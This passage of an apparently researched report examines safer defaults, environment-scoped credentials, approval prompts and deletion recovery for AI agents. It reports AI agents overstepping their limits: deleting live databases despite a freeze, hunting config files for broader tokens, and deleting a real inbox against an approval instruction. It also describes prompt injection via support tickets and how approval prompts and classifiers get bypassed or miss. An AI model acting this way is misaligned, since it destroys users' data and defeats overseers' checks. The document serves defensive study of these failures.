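Counts for each type of secret would show the block's effect. If recognized types fall while other types keep pace with uploads, the block is the most likely cause, because a general change in developers' habits should affect both. GitHub has the records to publish this comparison, but its two announcements give only totals. The stable number of secrets per repository that GitGuardian reported is weaker evidence, since it could have several causes.

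New AI services may issue keys in formats that GitHub's scanner does not yet detect. Until GitHub adds those formats, a block that works well for established services could miss much of the growth in leaked AI credentials.

### How slowly a default takes effect

A safer default for new deployments reduces exposure only as fast as people replace old deployments. A simple model with invented numbers shows how long that replacement can take.

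Suppose 10% of a tool's 1,000 running installations are exposed. The developer then changes the default, and only 1% of new installations are exposed. Each year, owners replace a fifth of the remaining old installations with new ones.

| | Old installations | Exposed old | New installations | Exposed new | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the change | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| After 1 year | 800 | 80 | 200 | 2 | 8.2% |
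| After 2 years | 640 | 64 | 360 | 3.6 | 6.8% |
| After 3 years | 512 | 51.2 | 488 | 4.9 | 5.6% |

As a formula, the share exposed after n years is:

10% × 0.8ⁿ + 1% × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

New installations are exposed at a tenth the rate of old ones, but total exposure takes more than three and a half years to fall by half. After ten years it is still 2%, twice the rate for new installations. A researcher who measured exposure after one year would find a drop of less than two percentage points, which changes in the sample could easily hide.

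Growth makes the result harder to interpret. If the tool has 10,000 running installations after three years, 51 of the 512 old ones and 95 of the 9,488 new ones are exposed. The exposed share has fallen from 10% to 1.5%, but the number of exposed installations has risen from 100 to 146, so attackers have more targets even though the default works as its developer intended.

#### Forced migration

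The developer could also apply the new setting to old installations. If every installation switched at the end of the first year, exposure would drop from 8.2% to 1% at once instead of falling gradually over a decade.

Some owners will refuse the change or opt out because it would break something. Suppose a quarter of the 800 old installations don't switch. If these are a random quarter, 20 of them are exposed. Another 6 of the 600 that switch and 2 of the 200 newer ones are also exposed, for a total of 28, or 2.8%. But the owners who refuse may be the ones whose systems depend on open access. If all 80 exposed installations are among the 200 that don't switch, forced migration achieves nothing. Something similar may have happened with S3, where the block spread without reducing the share of public buckets.

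A provider can reduce disruption by checking use first. AWS could have warned owners and then turned off the old metadata service on every server that had not used it for, say, three months. Based on Datadog's 2024 figures, this might have raised enforcement from 32% to nearly 70% without waiting for anyone to rebuild a server. Developers of software that people run on their own machines usually can't see how it is used or change its settings remotely. The closest equivalent is an update that won't start with the unsafe setting, but it won't reach owners who never update.

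### OpenClaw

Some AI tools tightened their defaults in 2025 and 2026. MCP Inspector began checking who sent it requests, and MCP's login rules became stricter, though logins stayed optional. Researchers have counted exposed installations most often for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant created by Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It was originally called Clawdbot, was renamed Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and became OpenClaw within days.

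OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Users can connect it to their email, calendar, code and smart-home devices. Its gateway connects the assistant to these apps, accounts and devices, and has a control panel that opens in a web browser. Anyone who can use that panel can direct the assistant, so an open gateway is far more dangerous than an ordinary web page left public by mistake.

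Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) confirms that the gateway already listened only on its own machine by default in January. Its developers made other defaults stricter over about six weeks:

- In early January, OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) locked down incoming direct messages by default.
- At the end of January, the first version under the name OpenClaw removed the option to run the gateway without a login.
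- In February, version 2026.2.19 made a login token the default wherever the owner had not chosen a method, and generated the token automatically. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also allowed running without a login again, but only as an explicit choice meant for a single machine.

The February reversal was probably sensible. A developer who uses the assistant on only one laptop has some reason to dislike a login, and might otherwise look for a less visible way around it. The same version's security check reports a missing login as critical if other machines can reach the gateway.

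Containers are still an exception, which OpenClaw's *Security* calls deliberate. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* explains that inside a container the gateway normally listens on every address, as many packaged copies of MongoDB do. Unlike those copies, it will not start that way unless the owner has set up a login.

#### How users got around the defaults

A local-only assistant is not much use to someone who wants to reach it from a phone. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that many users therefore rented a cheap cloud server, set the gateway to listen on every address and opened the control panel from home. The panel rejected the unencrypted connection, but its error message named the setting that would allow it.

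Changing that setting still left the login in place, though at the time the gateway accepted a token as short as the single letter "a". The other common workaround, which was worse, was to put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway to pass on requests from the internet. The gateway then treated every request as coming from its own machine, and in some setups let strangers in without a login.

Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, also noticed that the number of Moltbot installations kept rising after the project became OpenClaw. People were still installing a version that could run without a login, perhaps from old guides or copies. This is worse than in the replacement model, where every new installation gets the new default.

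#### Counts of exposed installations

The published counts range from about 21,000 to half a million. Censys made the January count itself. In March, the security site CyberDesserts ran a new search of Censys's data, described in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an Axios article, gives a Censys figure for October. The security company SecurityScorecard made separate counts, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports the first. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, gives the highest figure, citing other reports.

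| Date in 2026 | Origin of the count | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, all those seen in the period | More than 30,000 |
| Early in the year | SecurityScorecard, first count | 40,214 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, later count | 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, from Censys data | 63,070 |
| Late March | Reports cited in *ASTELD* | About 500,000 |
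| October | Censys | More than 54,000 |

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, and credits security warnings and safer configurations. The February figure of 135,000 comes from SecurityScorecard, however, while the end-of-March figure of 63,070 comes from Censys data. CyberDesserts considers the two methods comparable, but the half-million figure for late March is about eight times Censys's for the same period. A difference between two scanners' counts is therefore weak evidence that exposure fell.

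The figures based on Censys data moved the other way at first, nearly tripling from January to March, then fell by about 14% by October. They are more comparable, though not fully, because the January search looked for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", while the March search looked for software that Censys had identified as OpenClaw on four specific ports.

The number of exposed systems running any of 44 AI products rose by 63% over nine months, from about 164,000 to nearly 268,000, according to ClawBeat. The number running OpenClaw fell after March, which may be because of its safer defaults or because people lost interest in it. Measured from January, however, it grew faster than the total for the whole group. Without an estimate of how many people run OpenClaw, nobody can say what share of its installations is exposed.

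None of these totals measures the most important change, which was requiring a login by default. They count an installation as exposed if its control panel is reachable from the internet, and Censys found that most panels still asked for a token. An installation that added a login in February would therefore count as exposed both before and after. Testing the new default would require counting, over several months, the gateways that allow access without credentials. Grouping them by version would show whether they were old copies or new ones whose owners had weakened the settings.

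### AI services that start out open

Some newer AI services still default to the convenient option. When a customer sets up a resource in Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models, Azure creates long-lived keys and allows programs to log in with them. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organizations using Foundry keep this default. On Amazon Bedrock, a similar service, 17% of organizations use the equivalent keys, and nearly half do for Google's Gemini.

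The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Azure figure counts keys that are available and the others count keys in use, but the 97% is still striking. Datadog recommends short-lived credentials tied to the program that makes the request, which Azure supports. Customers seem to keep an unsafe default as readily as a safe one, so the company that sets the default greatly influences how many keys there are that could leak.

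Apps that people build by describing them to an AI can have the same problem. In November 2026 researchers found 35,578 apps built with Grok, xAI's AI model, that anyone could open without signing in, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). Many may be games or demonstrations meant to be shared. Others exposed internal data from X and about 30 other organizations, presumably without their makers knowing that strangers could get in.

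### The evidence for each change

The ratings in this table measure how well the published figures isolate the effect of each default. A weak rating does not mean the change was a bad idea.

| Change | Measured result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| S3 blocks public access to new buckets (April 2023) | Blocking rose from 73% to 79% in a year, while the public share stayed near 1.5% | Weak. No earlier figure, and no split between new and old buckets |
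| Azure blocks public access in new storage accounts (November 2023) | Public containers fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year | Moderate. Before and after, with S3 as a rough comparison |
| IMDSv2 enforced by default in some cases (from late 2022) | Enforcement rose from 21% to about half in two years, and in 2024 was 42% on new servers and 10% on old ones | Fairly strong for the setting, none for thefts prevented |
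| GitHub blocks recognized secrets in public repositories (February 2024) | Millions of uploads blocked | Strong that it stops some leaks, weak on what share |
| OpenClaw requires a login unless the owner opts out (January and February 2026) | Exposed control panels rose and then fell slightly | Very weak. The counts include panels with a login |
| MongoDB accepts only local connections (all downloads from late 2017) | Open servers fell by about 90% between 2015 and 2026 | Weak. Ransom attacks and hosted databases came in the same period |
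| Spring Boot closes most Actuator endpoints (version 2.0) | 2.3% of reachable copies served a heap dump years later | Very weak. No earlier figure |
| MCP Inspector requires authentication (June 2025) | No known count | None |

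## Permissions tied to one environment

The furniture retailer's agent could move into production unnoticed because its key covered both the test orders and the live ones. A company can instead tie permissions to one environment in several ways, listed here from the strongest separation to the weakest:

| Method | The check | Who performs it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud accounts or tenants | Does the caller belong to the account that owns the resource? | The cloud provider | Somebody grants access across the boundary, or both environments use the same resource |
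| Credentials for one environment | Does this credential cover this project or environment? | The service that receives the request | The agent finds a broader credential |
| Rules about labels | Does the resource have the right label? | The provider's permission system | The label is wrong, or the agent can change it |
| Read-only mode | Would the request change anything? | The database or the connector | Somebody leaves the mode off, or reading alone does the harm |

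### Separate accounts and tenants

A cloud provider normally refuses a request from one customer account to change something in another. If staging and production are in separate accounts, even an administrator key for staging can't delete a production database. New resources get the same protection without anyone writing a rule or attaching a label for each one.

Microsoft recommends using separate tenants as a "hard boundary" against intruders moving between systems, but acknowledges that this requires a good inventory of tenants and makes administration more complex at first. The boundary fails if somebody makes an exception to it, such as the access that let intruders get from Microsoft's old test tenant into its corporate one. It also offers little protection if a developer's laptop holds credentials for both tenants and an agent can read them.

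Microsoft has been removing unused tenants and applications under its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. The starting figures come from Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push*, and the latest come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). Microsoft published the others in April and November 2025.

| Date | Unused tenants removed | Unused applications removed | Credentials isolated |
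|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 5.75 million | 730,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 6.3 million in total | – | About 94% |
| November 2025 | A further 560,000 | A further 83,000 | About 98% |
| July 2026 | – | 1.4 million | 98.7% |

If the November tenants are in addition to April's total, Microsoft had removed about 6.9 million tenants by November. The 1.4 million applications are probably a running total too. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the tenants and applications had access to live systems, but probably most of them had none.

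The last column is more relevant to environment drift and appears to give the share of credentials that an intruder could not use to cross from one tenant or environment to another. The share that an intruder could use fell from about 6% to 1.3%. That is progress, but the intruders of 2023 needed only one application with the wrong access, so much still depends on what the remaining 1.3% can access.

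Microsoft has also created a separate group of tenants for testing, development and demonstrations, with strict access controls. This may matter as much as the removals, because people with an approved place to experiment have less reason to set up their own.

### Credentials for one environment

A company that keeps staging and production in one account can still give an agent a credential that works only for staging. Before August 2026, an access token from Supabase, which hosts databases for application developers, could do anything its owner's account could do, in every project. According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, tokens that a developer creates on the Supabase website are now limited by default to chosen projects and permissions.

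Supabase's token permissions distinguish development branches, which are test copies of a database, from production branches. An agent with permission only for development branches could create and reset test copies but could not merge one into production. The same limits apply when the agent uses Supabase's MCP server, where each tool requires a particular permission. Supabase checks the token, so the limits hold whatever the agent tries to do with it.

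Broader credentials are still easy to come by:

- Old tokens with full access keep working until they expire or their owner deletes them. They also cover projects created later, so a token from last year's experiment may open this year's live database.
- The usual browser login for Supabase's command-line program still creates a token with full access.
- Some commands connect with the database password, which the token's permissions don't limit.

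A narrow token therefore protects production only if the agent can't find anything broader, as the agent at PocketOS did.

Replit began separating development and production databases in July 2025, after its agent deleted a user's live data, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Both environments now read the database address from a setting called DATABASE_URL, which Replit gives a different value in each. When a user publishes an app, the code picks up the production address without anybody editing a file. The agent can change the development database but can only read a copy of the production one.

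The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it deletes a column from the development database, Replit makes the same change to the live database when the user next publishes. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks for approval, but a user who doesn't confirm that a column was renamed can lose its data.

The separation also depends on the app using databases that Replit manages. A user can connect an outside database, which may serve both environments. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original and the copy shared one database even after publication. Someone experimenting with the copy could have changed the original's live data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost a year after the deletion that prompted the new design.

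### Rules that check labels

A label, which AWS calls a tag, is a name and a value attached to a resource, such as "environment: staging". AWS lets customers write access rules that check a resource's labels, among other things. Suppose the retailer keeps all its storage volumes in one account and wants an agent to clean up staging. A simple rule might be:

```
allow delete_volume
    if caller == "staging-agent"
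    and volume.environment == "staging"

deny everything else
```

The agent sends only the volume's identifier. The permission system looks up the label itself, so the agent can't get past the rule by asserting that a volume belongs to staging. Three requests give these results:

| Volume the agent asks to delete | Label | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| orders-test | staging | Allow | The test orders disappear, as intended |
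| orders-live | production | Deny | The live orders are safe |
| product-photos | staging | Allow | The photos disappear from the test site and the live shop |

Somebody created the product-photos volume for staging and labelled it correctly. The live shop later began using the same photos, but nobody changed the label. The rule worked as written, but it let the agent delete live data because the permission system checks the volume's label, not which programs depend on it. Relabelling the volume "production" would have prevented the deletion, but the agent could then no longer clean up old test photos. Separate volumes for staging and production would solve both problems.

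The wording of the rule decides what happens when a label is missing or misspelled. The retailer could instead have written a rule that allows deletion unless the label is "production":

| Label | Allow only if "staging" | Allow unless "production" |
|---|---|---|
| staging | Allow | Allow |
| production | Deny | Deny |
| prod | Deny | Allow |
| None | Deny | Allow |

Under the first rule, a labelling mistake usually blocks some legitimate work, so somebody complains and fixes it. Under the second, the same mistake exposes a live volume and causes no error until the agent deletes the volume.

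The agent must also have no permission to edit labels. Otherwise it could relabel a live volume as staging, perhaps as a mistaken correction, and then delete it. A rule can avoid this problem by checking which account owns the volume instead of the label, because AWS records the owner itself and nobody can mistype it. This works only if the company has put staging and production in separate accounts.

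Variables that seem to name the environment can also mislead. In Replit's development workspace, a variable called REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT can have the value "production". Replit explains that this value describes its own platform, not the user's app, but a script or an agent could easily conclude that the app is running in production.

### AWS's conditions for agents

AWS launched previews of four MCP servers in late 2025. One of them lets an agent call more than 15,000 AWS operations, so a customer could hardly review them one by one. The servers add a marker to every request they pass on, and access rules can check for it. A company can therefore let its developers delete files but refuse the same deletion when it comes through one of these servers. Because AWS adds the marker, the caller can't forge or remove it. A company that runs its own MCP server has to add a similar marker in the server's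 code.

The marker shows how a request arrived, not which environment it affects. To let an agent delete files only in staging, a company would also need to check a label or an account.

AWS acknowledges a larger gap. Coding agents can often run commands directly on the developer's machine. A deletion sent that way uses the developer's own credentials and has no marker, so a rule against deletions through MCP doesn't apply. AWS recommends limiting the underlying role, which covers both MCP and direct commands. It also recommends taking away the agent's ability to run commands where possible, though this would make a coding agent much less useful.

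These rules can also stop working without anybody editing them. AWS at first controlled its MCP server with special permissions, which a company could deny to keep agents out. It later replaced those permissions with the marker, and its troubleshooting guide says the old deny rules "no longer have any effect". Until a company that had relied on one wrote a new rule, an agent could use the MCP server with whatever access its developer had.

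### Read-only modes

A read-only mode limits the damage when an agent reaches the wrong environment, though it does not separate environments. In the read-only mode of Supabase's MCP server, queries run as a database user that can read data but not change it. The server also turns off tools that make other changes, such as merging a branch or pausing a project. The database enforces the limit on queries, so the connector doesn't have to recognize every dangerous command.

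A second option, project scoping, restricts the server to one project. Supabase recommends using both options by default, but they apply only if they are included in the server's web address. Supabase's setup pages add them, but the basic example on its GitHub page has neither. Anyone who copies that example gives the agent access to every project in the organization.

Supabase tells users "Don't connect to production" and describes the server as a tool for development and testing. It suggests read-only mode for people who must use real data.

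Reading can be harmful too. Supabase gives the example of a customer who writes a support ticket telling the agent to copy a sensitive table into its reply. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. Read-only mode would stop the agent from saving the reply in the database, but the agent could still read the table and might send the contents elsewhere with another tool, such as email. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

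Supabase (2026) has since made it easier for companies to connect Claude to their databases. Under a system announced in August, an administrator authorizes the connection once, and each employee's agent gets that employee's existing permissions. This can be safer than before, when only an organization's owners could approve the connection. But an employee who can change live data can presumably now do so through Claude, which seems to conflict with the advice to avoid production. AWS recommends giving agents separate roles with narrower permissions than people have, because roles designed for people rely on human judgment.

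### Short-lived credentials

A company can also have credentials issued on demand, so that the agent never holds a permanent key. On AWS this takes four steps:

1. The program running the agent proves its identity to a token service and asks for a role.
2. It can attach a session policy, a list of limits for the current task.
3. If the role accepts that program, the service returns temporary credentials.
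4. The credentials expire at a set time, which is one hour in AWS's example.

A request succeeds only if both the role and the session policy allow it, so the policy can restrict the role's permissions but not add to them. For example, if the role can read and delete files but the policy allows only reading, the agent can only read.

Expiry mainly limits the harm from leaks. Most of the leaked keys that GitGuardian retested still worked years later. A one-hour credential in the same public files would have been useless to almost everybody who found it. A fast thief could still use one, however. AWS recorded an attacking agent that tested its stolen credentials within ten seconds.

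Expiry protects much less against misuse by the agent itself. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, well before a one-hour credential would expire. An intruder who controls the agent can also keep requesting new credentials, as the intruder at Capital One could. During the session, only the credential's scope limits the damage, so the session policy in the second step matters more than the expiry time.

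Supabase offers temporary database access that lasts from minutes to 90 days, and a project's owner has to turn the feature on. A 90-day limit is much better than a password that never expires, but it is long enough for a trial to end and for everyone to forget about it.

### Checking every tool call

Cloud permissions usually stay the same from one task to the next. An agent that sometimes needs to send email can therefore send it during tasks that don't require email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have the same access to all their tools regardless of the task.

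*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that writes new permissions for each task. A language model reads the user's request and lists the permitted tool calls, including limits on their arguments. The list might allow a Slack message to Alice but not to anyone else. Ordinary software then blocks any call that isn't on the list, so an agent can't get a forbidden call approved by arguing for it.

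The list may need to change as the agent learns more about the task. The language model proposes each change, and a logic program checks whether the new list would permit any call that the old one blocked. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. A malicious email might trick the language model into proposing a new permission, but that permission would still need approval.

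The researchers tested Progent against prompt injection on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten other scenarios.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | Attacks that succeeded with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all new permissions approved | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first list never changed | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviewed new permissions | 39.9% | 0% |
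| ASB, all new permissions approved | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, though slightly fewer with some other language models. A cruder defence, which allowed or blocked whole tools regardless of their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and left more legitimate tasks unfinished. On ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

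These results are strong, but both sets of tasks test whether an agent obeys harmful instructions planted by an attacker, not whether it confuses staging with production. They don't show whether Progent would stop an agent that misjudges its own task, as the one at PocketOS apparently did. Progent might have stopped that agent, since a list of allowed actions written for a routine staging job would probably not include deleting a volume.

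Progent would be harder to apply if the job did require deleting staging volumes. Its rules check a tool's name and arguments, and the only argument might be an identifier that doesn't show which environment the volume belongs to. Somebody would have to list the staging volumes in advance, or the cloud provider would have to check a label. One way of installing Progent also can't cover an agent's built-in tools, the same gap AWS describes for agents that run commands directly.

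*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that pick a more powerful tool than they need, which is a closer match to the PocketOS accident. It examines two remedies. One is an instruction to prefer less powerful tools and to retry at the same privilege level after an error. The other is further training to treat extra privileges as a last resort. Both could make an accident less likely, but neither changes what the agent's credentials allow.

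### Evidence from live use

No provider has published evidence that any of these measures reduced the number of incidents. Microsoft has the best figures from live systems, but they count removed tenants and isolated credentials, not break-ins. Replit has not released how many live databases its agent damaged before and after the separation. AWS has published no results for its conditions. Supabase wrote that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP, but it did not compare customers who used its restrictions with those who didn't. Progent has only laboratory results.

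The case for separate accounts and narrow credentials therefore rests on how they work, and it is a good case because a company can test the limit directly. In Supabase's guide, readers create a token for one project's settings, then send one request that should succeed and one that should fail. Such a test proves that a particular token can't do a particular thing, but it doesn't measure how often an agent will find a different token.

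### Whether narrow permissions last

A common objection to narrow permissions is that they slow people down, so somebody soon widens them. AWS describes this happening to agents when developers add permissions for new tools and don't remove the unused ones. An agent that began with read-only access can end up able to delete data in several services. AWS recommends quarterly reviews but gives no figures on how common the problem is.

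The closest thing to a measurement is a survey in which 74% of organizations said that agents often end up with more access than they need. Kaplan cites it in *How a Long-Lived API Credential Let an AI Agent Delete Production Data*. Kaplan's employer, Aembit, sells access controls for software and commissioned the survey. The figure also combines permissions that somebody widened with those that were too broad from the start, and only the widened ones support the objection.

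In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for separate development and production databases but finds them "honestly a little annoying" during fast development. Another suggests entering the development database's address in the production settings, which would undo the separation.

Only 6% of Progent's permission changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which gives some idea of how often narrow permissions interrupt people. That figure is a share of changes, not tasks. If every task involved five changes, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 27% of tasks would be interrupted at least once (1 − 0.94⁵). Many people would accept that rate for work on a live database, but perhaps not for an afternoon's experiment in staging.

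Removing some permissions, such as the Capital One firewall's access to credit card applications, disrupts almost nothing. Permissions that an agent needs once a month are harder to remove, because without them the agent hits an error at an inconvenient moment, and the quickest fix is a key with broader access.

When Supabase introduced its limited tokens, it didn't allow their permissions to be changed after creation. A developer who needs more access has to delete the token and create a new one. This prevents a token from gradually gaining permissions, but it gives developers who expect to need more access later a reason to request too much at the start.

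## Approval, delayed deletion and separate backups

A narrow credential can't protect data that an agent must be able to delete to do its task. A company can also tell the model what not to do, ask a person to approve risky actions, or keep deleted data recoverable. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and an approval prompt works only if somebody pays attention to it. Delayed deletion and separate backups depend on the storage platform, so they work the same way however the model or the user behaves.

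### Instructions to the model

Replit's agent deleted a live database despite what *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) calls "an explicit freeze". The agent at PocketOS broke its safety rules and then quoted them.

An instruction can also work in a test and fail on live data. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to a real inbox and told it to suggest deletions but wait for approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the software seems to have dropped the instruction when it condensed the conversation to fit the model's working memory. OpenClaw started deleting email, and Yue couldn't stop it from a phone.

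*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files. In 38 of them the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's working memory. Some reports fall into both groups. A more obedient model would help when instructions are ignored, but not when they are no longer in its memory.

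Instructions are still worth writing, since they take almost no effort and presumably prevent some mistakes, though nobody has measured how many. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that measures applied to the model, including its instructions, affect what an agent tends to do but not what it can do.

### How often people approve

Claude Code originally asked its user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 97% by August 2026. Users could approve this often without being careless, because most requests are for harmless commands. They also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, though they may have done so because they wanted a different design and not because the plans were dangerous.

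Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to replace these prompts.

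Independent surveys also suggest that many approvals get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

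*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures are probably worse. But 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully than others.

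Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge a request for approval. A prompt with the command that deleted PocketOS's database would not have shown which environment the command affected. At DataTalks.Club, the owner approved the deletion without knowing that the list of systems to delete had changed.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a way to show a command's effects before deciding whether to keep them. The software takes a snapshot of a container, runs the command in the container, and has a language model compare the results with the user's request. The software then keeps the results or restores the snapshot. This works for files inside the container, but restoring the snapshot wouldn't bring back a database that the command had deleted through a cloud provider's API.

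### What happens when there are fewer prompts

A sandbox reduces permission prompts by making some actions safe enough to allow without asking. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in its workspace but blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%, but does not report how many accidents happened with and without it. The sandbox is less useful for an agent whose job is to work on a live database, because somebody has to open the connection to that database.

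Automatic review uses a language model to check risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. In one example of what the classifier is meant to block, an agent gets a login error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens, which closely resembles the PocketOS accident.

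In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). In an earlier evaluation on 52 real actions where Claude had gone too far, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. This mistake matters more for environment drift than missing an obviously malicious command, because an agent that confuses staging with production usually appears to be doing its job.

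The closest evidence on actual harm comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, not to all sessions. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm.

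Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, now also offers automatic review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that about 7% of conversations in this mode lead to an interruption, and that some business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures don't show how far interruptions fell, because the first counts conversations and the second counts actions. Cursor doesn't give an accident rate.

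#### Fewer prompts with weaker protection

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of handling permissions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the assigned task.

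| How the assistant got permission | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model decided which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person set standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The standing rules cut prompts by about 40%, yet the group that used them stopped the fewest excess actions. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, but the study can't confirm this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

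The model in the second group referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A reviewer that spots every problem therefore achieves little if it leaves the decision to someone who usually agrees. Claude Code partly avoids this by sending a blocked action back to the agent first.

Participants who had to review every action stopped 59.6% of the bad ones, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third were out of bounds. The testers had to notice a single dangerous command among ordinary ones, which is probably closer to normal work with a coding agent.

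Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, which seems at odds with its own experiment. The recommendation is sensible if a company keeps approvals rare and shows the reviewer what the change will affect, because someone who checks one planned database change a week is better placed to judge it than someone answering the fiftieth prompt of the day. Anthropic's experiment did not test approvals under those conditions.

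### Making deletion reversible

Deletion protection is a setting that makes every request to delete a resource fail until somebody turns it off. It stops a single mistaken command, but if the agent's credential can also change the setting, the agent may turn it off and try again.

With delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, the platform marks a resource as deleted but keeps the data for a set time. A backup is a separate copy, and it protects against deletions made with a credential only if that credential can't also delete the backup.

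#### What Railway changed

After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour recovery period for volumes deleted on its website to those deleted through its API. Abdelwahab says the company now also delays deleting a volume's backups, and plans to make it clearer how much access each token gives. Railway's 1 May announcement, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), says an "overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip".

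In a later reply in the help thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's automated support said that nobody, including staff, can shorten the 48-hour delay. This matters because a delay that the agent's token could skip would offer little protection. Another thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, mentions that Railway emails the customer a restoration link when it schedules a deletion. Both customers had thought deletion was broken because their volumes were still visible. That confusion is a minor drawback, and one of the volumes cost only about two cents a month.

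The delay covers the deletion of a whole volume, not changes to the data inside it. If an agent drops 87 tables, as in the case Prisma describes, the volume still exists, so there is no volume deletion to cancel. The owner then needs a backup from before the change to recover the data. Railway has not published how many volumes customers have restored since May.

#### The loss from one wrong deletion

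Suppose the furniture retailer's live database holds 100,000 orders and gains 12 an hour. At 14:50 an agent deletes the database. The last hourly backup ran at 14:00, so ten orders have arrived since then. The company keeps its backups for 30 days and has no other copies.

| Protection | Orders lost if somebody notices within 48 hours | Orders lost if nobody notices for 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly backups that the same credential can erase | 100,000 | 100,000 |
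| Hourly backups under another credential | 10 | 10 |
| 48-hour deletion delay, no backups | 0 | 100,000 |
| Delay and separate backups | 0 | 10 |

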